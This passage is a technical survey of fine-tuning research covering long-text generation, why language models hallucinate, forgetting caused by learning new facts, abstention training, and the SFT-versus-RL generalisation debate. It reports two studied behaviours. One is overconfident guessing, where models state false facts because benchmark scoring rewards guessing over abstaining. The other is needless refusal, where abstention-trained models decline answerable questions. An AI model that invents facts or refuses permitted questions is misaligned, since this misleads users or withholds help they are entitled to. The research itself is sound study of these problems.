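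These scores do not count contradictions. A chapter can follow its plan but give a character the wrong name, and one that departs from its plan may still be consistent with everything before it. Repetition is easier to recognise. Zierstek and colleagues report that in sufficiently long outputs, the model began repeating itself and did not recover. They had deliberately trained it until its output had low entropy, which may have contributed.

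### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to write long texts by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations of such texts. Reward models scored length, writing quality and structure. The trained model outperformed models fine-tuned on long demonstrations, on WritingBench and in direct comparisons between answers. But it also learned to reason about a text before writing it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. A high WritingBench score is also weak evidence that distant pages of a document are consistent with each other.

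In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap on a different kind of long task. Their model answers several questions by searching for information over many turns. After each turn, the software deletes most of the earlier text, so the model must keep what it needs in a running summary. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on pairs of questions and fine-tuned another on GPT-4o demonstrations containing one, two or three questions.

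| Questions in the task | Correct answers, reinforcement learning | Correct answers, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The figures are averages per task. Reinforcement learning was better at every length, including the lengths that the demonstrations covered. The fine-tuned model almost completely failed on tasks with more than four questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning did much better on tasks longer than those in its training, but it still answered only 12% of the questions correctly when there were 16.

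The scoring rule may explain much of the collapse. An attempt scored zero if its formatting tags did not match or if it gave the wrong number of answers. A model that had learned from its demonstrations to give at most three answers would score zero on a 16-question task, even if all three were correct. Reinforcement learning used this score as its reward, so it trained the model directly on what the test measured.

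The training text also came from different sources. The fine-tuned model imitated GPT-4o, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts would help separate the benefit of on-policy data from that of the reward, and including tasks with 16 questions in the demonstrations would show whether the collapse came from their short length. Even then, the test would cover only lists of brief answers, which require memory and persistence but do not have to agree with one another as the pages of a leaflet do.

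## Why are fluent answers sometimes false, and how can fine-tuning make this worse?

A document can follow its plan and never contradict itself, yet still be false. A model sees grammar and style in almost every text it learns from, but many facts appear in only one of those texts. For example, it sees many sentences in which a phone number follows words like "call the pharmacy on", so it learns to put digits there. It may see the correct number for a particular hospital's pharmacy only once, or never. When a patient asks for that number, the model can write a correctly formatted one either way, and the patient can't tell from the style of the answer whether the number is right.

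A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models are most likely to hallucinate about rare facts, as Min and colleagues found with biographies of obscure people.

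### Facts that appear only once

Rare facts cause errors because models make statements that are not in their training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show why a model that fits its data well must do this. They consider an ideal case in which every training document is true, contains at most one fact and is drawn independently from the same distribution. The facts are arbitrary, like what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday and where, so the training data can't be used to tell whether an unseen statement is true.

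The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 butterflies in a survey are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how often real text will state a fact that is missing from the training data.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. (The entropy calibration of Braverman and colleagues is a different property, which concerns a model's total uncertainty.) Real text contains new facts, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside its training data. It cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest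 version of the result, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge s - c - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, $c$ measures how far the model is from calibration, $F$ is the number of true facts, $H$ is the number of similar false statements, and $n$ is the number of training documents. For many kinds of information $F/H$ is tiny, and $n$ is very large for current models, so the terms containing them are negligible, leaving approximately $s - c$.

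The result does not cover every kind of error. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. The same is true of facts that appear many times, as the titles of books and articles usually do, and as the usual dose of a common painkiller does in thousands of texts. Models did invent titles, however, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. More data does not necessarily reduce the share of facts that appear only once. That share can stay constant under a power-law distribution, just as new rare words keep turning up in Cao and colleagues' explanation of drift.

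### A worked example with birthdays

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their setup, each question has one correct answer, and knowing it doesn't help with other questions. Each training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million answers about birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a person's birthday. Write $N$ for the number of answers, $s$ for the share that appear once and $m$ for the number of wrong dates per person, which is 364. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with an error rate of at least

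$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta = 0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta = 0.180 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A calibrated model therefore gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example, so the limit is nearly exact. It needs a large dataset, however. With only 10,000 answers, the third term would be 0.90 and the limit would rule nothing out.

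A simpler calculation gives the same figure. About 20% of questions will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model gives a wrong date about 19.9% of the time.

Log-loss explains why the model guesses. Suppose every answer in the training data gives a date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for a person it has not seen, the loss on the correct date is 5.9 nats. If it assigns 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates, the loss is 10.5 nats. Training therefore favours guessing. Adding "I don't know" answers to the data does not solve the problem, because they mark facts the writers did not know, which differ from the facts the model lacks.

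### From judging statements to writing them

The birthday result follows from a more general link between writing true statements and recognising them. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Then imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts, as common as they are in the training distribution $p$, and half are errors picked evenly from $E$. A language model can take this test if it accepts every text to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects the rest. If $e$ is the share of items it gets wrong, then

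$$\text{error rate when writing} \ge 2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of texts that the model accepts, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the total probability of $A$ under the model and under $p$. Since $e$ is the average of the mistake rates on the two halves of the test, $2e$ is the probability under $p$ of valid texts outside $A$, plus the share of all errors that lie inside $A$.

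The model gives each error inside $A$ a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the total probability of these errors is at least their share of $E$. Outside $A$, the model's total probability is at most $\delta$ below that of $p$. Each valid text there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the formula.

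For questions, the formula uses the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each one. In the birthday example, the model gives each date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date for that person as wrong, including the right one. It therefore misjudges 20% of the valid half of the test and none of the errors, so $e$ is 10%. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the formula gives a lower limit of 20% − 2/364, or about 19.5%.

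The link also covers errors about facts that follow a pattern, if the model represents the pattern poorly. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. It processes text as tokens, which can obscure individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Spelling out letters would not help a model give a birthday missing from its training data, so the two kinds of error need different fixes.

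### What the bounds assume

Both results are weak if the model is far from calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising the log-loss pushes a model towards calibration. If $\delta$ is not zero, one could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by one constant and rescaling, and training a flexible model should achieve such a simple improvement. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point.

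Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under the same assumptions about facts, a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability. Without an extra assumption about how likely the unseen facts are, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not weaken in this way.

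The bounds share two strong assumptions about facts. The first is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and the second is that a fact is anything the source of the training data can produce. Under the second assumption, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia does not contain. The first assumption fits a leaflet poorly, because a leaflet is full of new sentences that follow from known ones, such as a weekly total worked out from a daily dose, and these are far more likely to be true than a random statement. The bounds fit the pharmacy's phone number much better.

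*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a more hopeful theory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any countable collection of formal languages, an algorithm can learn from examples alone to write new correct strings and eventually stop making errors. That algorithm may write any correct strings, whereas a calibrated model must match the frequencies of real text.

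In practice, models can also be more confident in their guesses than a calibrated model would be. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models began to learn facts about these people, they made overconfident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data.

### Grading that rewards guessing

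Training after pretraining can reduce hallucinations, but it has not removed them. Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave partial credit.

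*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects $q - (1 - q)L$ points from answering, which is positive only if

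$$q > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that is 60% confident should answer when there is no penalty for errors. If an error loses 3 points, answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, and the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% confident.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects developers' reasons to use a simple safeguard against wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong and correct answers in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Stating the scoring rule in the questions gave developers a reason to adopt it.

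The argument describes an incentive but does not measure how much hallucination it causes. Developers sometimes accept fewer correct answers in exchange for fewer errors, as with GPT-5-mini. A single penalty also counts all errors equally, although Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The incentive still matters for SFT because developers use accuracy scores to choose their data and checkpoints. If the hospital picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers, it may pick the one that guesses most.

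### New facts in the demonstrations

SFT can also introduce errors. An expert who writes a demonstration may include facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Several researchers, including John Schulman in a 2023 talk, suspected that training on such demonstrations teaches a model to make things up, because it learns to give answers for which it has no basis.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. Their short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", covered 12 kinds of relation. To find out which facts the model had already learned, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was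 right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right all ten times.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With half of the facts unknown, accuracy on new test questions peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), it had learned all the facts, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Leaving out the unknown facts barely changed the peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline.

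The decline was close to linear. Let $k$ and $u$ be the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. Across all the datasets and epochs, the best fit for test accuracy, in percent, was

$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

which explained 86% of the variation. If half of the dataset consists of unknown facts, learning all of them costs about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

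Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, a model trained on the locations of unfamiliar places made more errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a general habit of answering without a basis. In the most extreme case, when they trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on test facts that the model had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

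The model reached a higher peak accuracy when trained on facts it sometimes got right (43.6%) than on facts it already knew well (40.5%). SFT therefore taught the model to retrieve knowledge it already had, so its effect went beyond style and format.

Stopping training early, removing unknown facts from the training data, and changing the answers for those facts to "I don't know" each reduced the damage. None of these methods helps a hospital that wants the model to learn the new facts. The experiment also covered only one model and very short answers. It is much harder to decide whether a model already knows the contents of an eight-page leaflet than whether it knows a short answer.

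### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Lower test accuracy could mean that the model had lost facts or never known them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by testing only facts that the model already knew well when fine-tuning began. In its experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly.

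Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capital of a country or the language of a book. They kept other known facts out of the training data for testing. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

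| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT on known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| SFT of feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| SFT of attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A transformer's attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, so it kept the old ones. This method suits a hospital that wants to change only the format of its model's answers. It was not enough in two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, where Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of weight matrix within the attention layers.

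Self-distillation let the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format. They saved a frozen copy of this model as a teacher, then continued training on all 16,000 facts with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_\theta),$$

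where the second term averages the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the training text, and $\lambda$ is 1. The demonstrations pull the model towards the new answers while the teacher holds the rest of its distribution in place. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak.

Penalties on changes to the model's weights were much less effective. The best of them kept accuracy at 83%, as did LoRA, a popular method that restricts training to small added matrices. Self-distillation depended on the teacher's ranking of likely answers. In a separate test, matching the teacher on only its 76 most likely tokens worked as well as matching it on the whole vocabulary, while matching it on 76 random tokens had no effect.

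The two larger models showed the same pattern. Compared with training on known facts only, they lost 11 to 12 points under standard SFT and 2 to 3 points with self-distillation. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less well. In the small model, accuracy on facts it had only sometimes got right fell from about 64% to 43%.

These experiments were deliberately severe, since half of the data was new and training continued for dozens of epochs. Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But the peak was higher than the base model's accuracy, so standard SFT finished only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six answers on the 229-question test. Self-distillation did not noticeably reduce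 the quality of the model's responses to instructions.

### Why does learning one fact damage another?

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the forgetting. Schulman and others proposed that the model copies the behaviour of answering without knowledge. If so, any unknown fact should do about the same damage. If the cause is limited capacity, new facts push out old ones, so the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If the cause is interference, new facts disturb old ones with similar internal representations, so the damage should depend on how similar they are.

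To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had labels built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the training were otherwise the same, and the model learned every new fact in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, compared with about 4 points after training on a million random identifiers.

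They also replaced one or two tokens in the name-like labels with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representations of each kind of label with those of real cities, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

| Label of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy with 10,000 new facts |
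|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against the limited-capacity explanation, at least at this scale, because the model stored a million facts with random labels and forgot little. It also counts against the copied-behaviour explanation, since the model learned to answer questions about unknown places in every case. That explanation could still hold if the model learned to make up answers only for places with odd labels. The habit would then spread further when the labels looked like real names, producing the same pattern.

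The test also covers only facts that the model once knew, so it leaves out an important kind of hallucination, false answers about things the model never knew. Copied behaviour may matter more in those cases. Gekhman and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which models' answers to unfamiliar questions closely resembled the answers to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data.

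A simple model of memory shows how interference could work. Suppose the model represents each place $x$ by a vector $k_x$, its key, and each country $y$ by a vector $u_y$. It answers with the country whose vector best matches what its memory returns for the key. One training step on a new place $j$ with country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

$$\eta \, \langle u_y, u_a - \bar u \rangle \, \langle k_j, k_h \rangle,$$

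where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because their keys are similar. A random identifier has a key less like Milan's, so the same lesson has less effect. Over many new facts, the disturbance grows with their number and with the square of the similarity. The model forgets Milan's country when Greece, or another wrong answer, overtakes Italy.

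The formula gives the right order within the table, but it does not predict the size of the effect. If it used the measured similarities directly, it would predict far more disturbance from a million random identifiers than from 10,000 name-like places. In the experiment, the identifiers caused less forgetting, about 4 points compared with 10.3 for the places. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, partly because it simplifies how a real network stores facts.

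Zucchet and colleagues also found evidence of interference. When they fine-tuned their small models on biographies of new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while the attention patterns barely changed. They reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention layers, which suggests that the interference occurs in the feed-forward layers. Their models lost old facts before learning many new ones, whereas in the experiments of Gekhman and Kaplan, models lost old facts as they learned new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

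Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, attribute more of the problem to attention. They fine-tuned models on four kinds of fact about invented people, such as their university and year of birth. When every training example of one kind was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the training data included some known facts of that kind. Models that had learned new facts attended less to the person's name in a question, and adding a few known facts near the end of training restored both attention and accuracy. These results are consistent with a cause in the feed-forward layers, because changes there alter the input to later attention layers.

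Dang and colleagues also found that errors spread mainly between questions that share words, even when their meanings differ. Kaplan and colleagues built their name-like labels from pieces of real names, so their results may partly reflect shared tokens too. Medicine names often share parts, as atenolol and bisoprolol do, so a hospital has reason to be careful with them. Fine-tuning on leaflets for a new beta blocker could cause more errors about existing beta blockers than fine-tuning on leaflets for an unrelated product, although these experiments did not test medicines.

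## Can demonstrations teach a model to obey the rules of a domain?

A domain rule is a requirement set by a field or an organisation. An accurate hospital leaflet can still break one, for example by leaving out a warning that the hospital requires. Domain rules differ in what a checker needs in order to find a violation.

A program can check some rules from the text of the answer alone. For example, if every leaflet must contain the sentence "Keep out of the reach of children", the program can search for it. SFT teaches such a rule well because every demonstration contains the sentence, just as every demonstration shows the format. Software can also insert the sentence afterwards or force the model to produce it during generation.

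Other rules depend on context. An insurer may allow its assistant to advise customers only on their own contracts. "You are covered for water damage" can obey the rule for one customer and break it for another, so the checker also needs the contract. Demonstrations can teach this rule only if their prompts include the contracts and some customers ask about contracts they do not hold. Otherwise the model never sees a case where the rule changes the answer.

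The hardest rules to teach concern the knowledge behind an answer, such as "make no unverified claim". The sentence "The usual dose is 500 mg" reads the same whether or not anyone has verified it. If the model must take every claim from an approved document in the prompt, the rule becomes one about context, because a checker can compare the answer with the document. If the model answers from memory, whether it obeys the rule depends on what it learned in training.

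### The writer does not know what the model knows

Suppose a pharmacist writing demonstrations for the hospital's assistant looks up a common painkiller and a rare antibiotic in a handbook, then writes "The usual dose is 500 mg" for both. Both claims are true and verified, so the pharmacist has followed the rule.

Suppose the painkiller's dose appeared in thousands of the model's training texts, and the model gives the correct number a probability of 0.9. The antibiotic's dose never appeared, so the model gives ten plausible numbers, including the correct one, a probability of 0.1 each. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the correct number up nine times as strongly for the antibiotic. The painkiller demonstration teaches the model to state a dose it has already learned, while the antibiotic demonstration teaches it to state a dose for which it has no basis. The text doesn't show the pharmacist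 checking the dose, so the model cannot learn to imitate the check.

Replacing both answers with "I can't confirm the dose" would cause the opposite problem, because the model would learn to withhold the painkiller's dose.

| Demonstration | The model has learned the dose | The model has not learned the dose |
|---|---|---|
| States the dose | Teaches recall | Teaches invention |
| Declines to state it | Teaches needless refusal | Teaches justified abstention |

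The pharmacist cannot tell which column applies, and the correct column may differ between two models trained on the same demonstrations. To teach abstention, developers therefore have to test the model before they decide what to put in the demonstrations.

### Teaching a model to abstain

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a way to measure both answering too often and declining too often. It divides the test questions into those the original model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. After training, the model should still answer the first group and decline the second.

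R-Tuning (2024) applies the same idea to the training data. Developers sample several answers to each question, change the demonstration to "I don't know" where the model seems uncertain, and then fine-tune as usual. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Tuning with standard SFT on 19,200 general-knowledge questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including two kinds of question not in the training data.

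| Test questions | Training | Correct | Declined | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Standard SFT | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| General knowledge | R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Biomedical | Standard SFT | 53.4% | 0.0% | 46.6% |
| Biomedical | R-Tuning | 27.9% | 65.6% | 6.5% |
| Multiple-choice science | Standard SFT | 77.6% | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Multiple-choice science | R-Tuning | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% |

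On the biomedical questions, R-Tuning removed most of the false answers but also about half of the correct ones. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, it scores higher than standard SFT when the penalty $L$ for a false answer is above 0.64 points. A hospital would probably set $L$ much higher than that for questions about doses.

On the multiple-choice questions, $L$ would have to be above 3.3. The model declined 88% of them, although after standard SFT it answered most correctly. It had carried over the habit of declining to a new format, but not the judgement of when to decline. Qwen2.5 7B, the other model tested, declined 45% of the same questions.

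Gao and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning and re-estimates what the model knows throughout training. The model trained this way answered 57.7% of the biomedical questions correctly and 9.5% falsely, so the large loss of correct answers under R-Tuning was avoidable.

Long answers need a finer method, because one answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) rewrote 3,468 demonstrations to fit what the base model Qwen3 4B knows. In their method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each demonstration into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims, or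 replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little remains.

About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed this test. To compare the resulting demonstrations with three other sets, Becker and colleagues asked models fine-tuned on each set for biographies of 500 people.

| Demonstrations | People declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
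| Replaced with the base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Claims with low model confidence removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. Removing low-confidence claims left about 6,100 unsupported claims but lost almost no supported ones. Using the base model's own answers did not help, because those answers also contain made-up claims.

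The version of FActScore in this experiment makes Recall Rewrite look better than it is. The score rose from 34% to 76%, but it counts every refusal as a fully supported answer, and the model refused for half of the people. Most of these refusals were justified, because the model trained on the original demonstrations had made false claims about those people.

Needless refusals were more common in another test, which mixed ordinary questions with questions about invented things. Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 51% to 79%, but it also raised the rate on answerable questions from 24% to 47%. In a test of instruction-following, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

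Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the demonstrations while keeping the same 302 refusals. When all the claims that required knowledge were known, the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were known it declined 13, and when none were it declined 4. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can link refusing with unfamiliar subjects only if its other demonstrations do not state unfamiliar facts. The demonstration answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, which may have contributed.

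A model trained to abstain on some questions may also fail to abstain on new ones that lead to the same kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) fine-tuned models to refuse questions they had answered falsely. For one type of false answer, in which the model's internal states vary from subject to subject, the model refused only 33% of new test questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly between subjects and models. Later training can also weaken abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced it by 24%.

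### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game and a navigation task to test whether a model that learns a rule from examples can apply it to cases the examples do not cover.

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, the prompt changes their values to 11, 12 and 13. With a king, an ace, a 2 and a 3, the training rule allows (10 − 2) × 3 × 1 = 24. Under the new rule, the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 3 + 1. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. It learns to move with commands such as "north" and "east", but the test requires "left" and "right".

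Chu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B that had already had some SFT. They trained one copy further with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, both on the original rule only. The table shows performance on the new rule, measured as the share of games won in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
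|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse at every version of the new rule and left it almost unable to navigate with the new commands. The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is weaker in the card game, where the model trained with it still lost about 85% of games. Reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier SFT for a usable output format.

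Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the demonstrations for the failure. Every training prompt in such an experiment states the same rule, so the model can ignore that part of the prompt without increasing its loss. They tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, success fell to zero.

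The researchers then gave the models the same new prompt but had the software accept only the old commands. Qwen2.5 7B solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play the game well but was ignoring the instruction about which commands to use. This explanation did not fit every case, since the same model did not keep to the old card values.

To make the models read the instruction, Lin and colleagues replaced the commands in each Sokoban demonstration with random words and explained them in the prompt. They varied the values of the face cards in the same way. Separately, they tried demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

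| Training | Sokoban with numbered commands | Sokoban with a larger grid and two boxes | Card game with face cards as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts alone were enough when the rule only renamed the commands. They barely helped with the new card values from Chu and colleagues, which require arithmetic with numbers the model had not seen in the game. There, the improvement came from adding reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test. The main exception was a card game with five cards, where a Llama model won 37% of games after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

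The comparison favours SFT in some respects. The reasoning demonstrations came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so part of SFT's success depended on reinforcement learning. They also reported results from the checkpoints that had the best average test results. Still, the experiment shows that the next-token loss does not prevent a model from following a new rule.

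Two studies from 2026 extend the dispute to general reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, they found the weak transfer that earlier researchers reported. But when they continued for eight passes, performance on many tests dipped and then rose above its starting level. Qwen3 14B improved from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming problems.

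This recovery depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the programming score to 20%. Even with the good data, a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, and it kept imitating the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Experiments that use small models, poor solutions or short training can therefore underestimate how well SFT generalises.

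Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons gave SFT much less data. In their experiment on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning sampled eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT usually trains on one correct solution per problem. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem scored lower.

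They then increased the SFT data in steps. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close to reinforcement learning's score on general reasoning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number reinforcement learning had produced, brought SFT to the same score. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3 14B.

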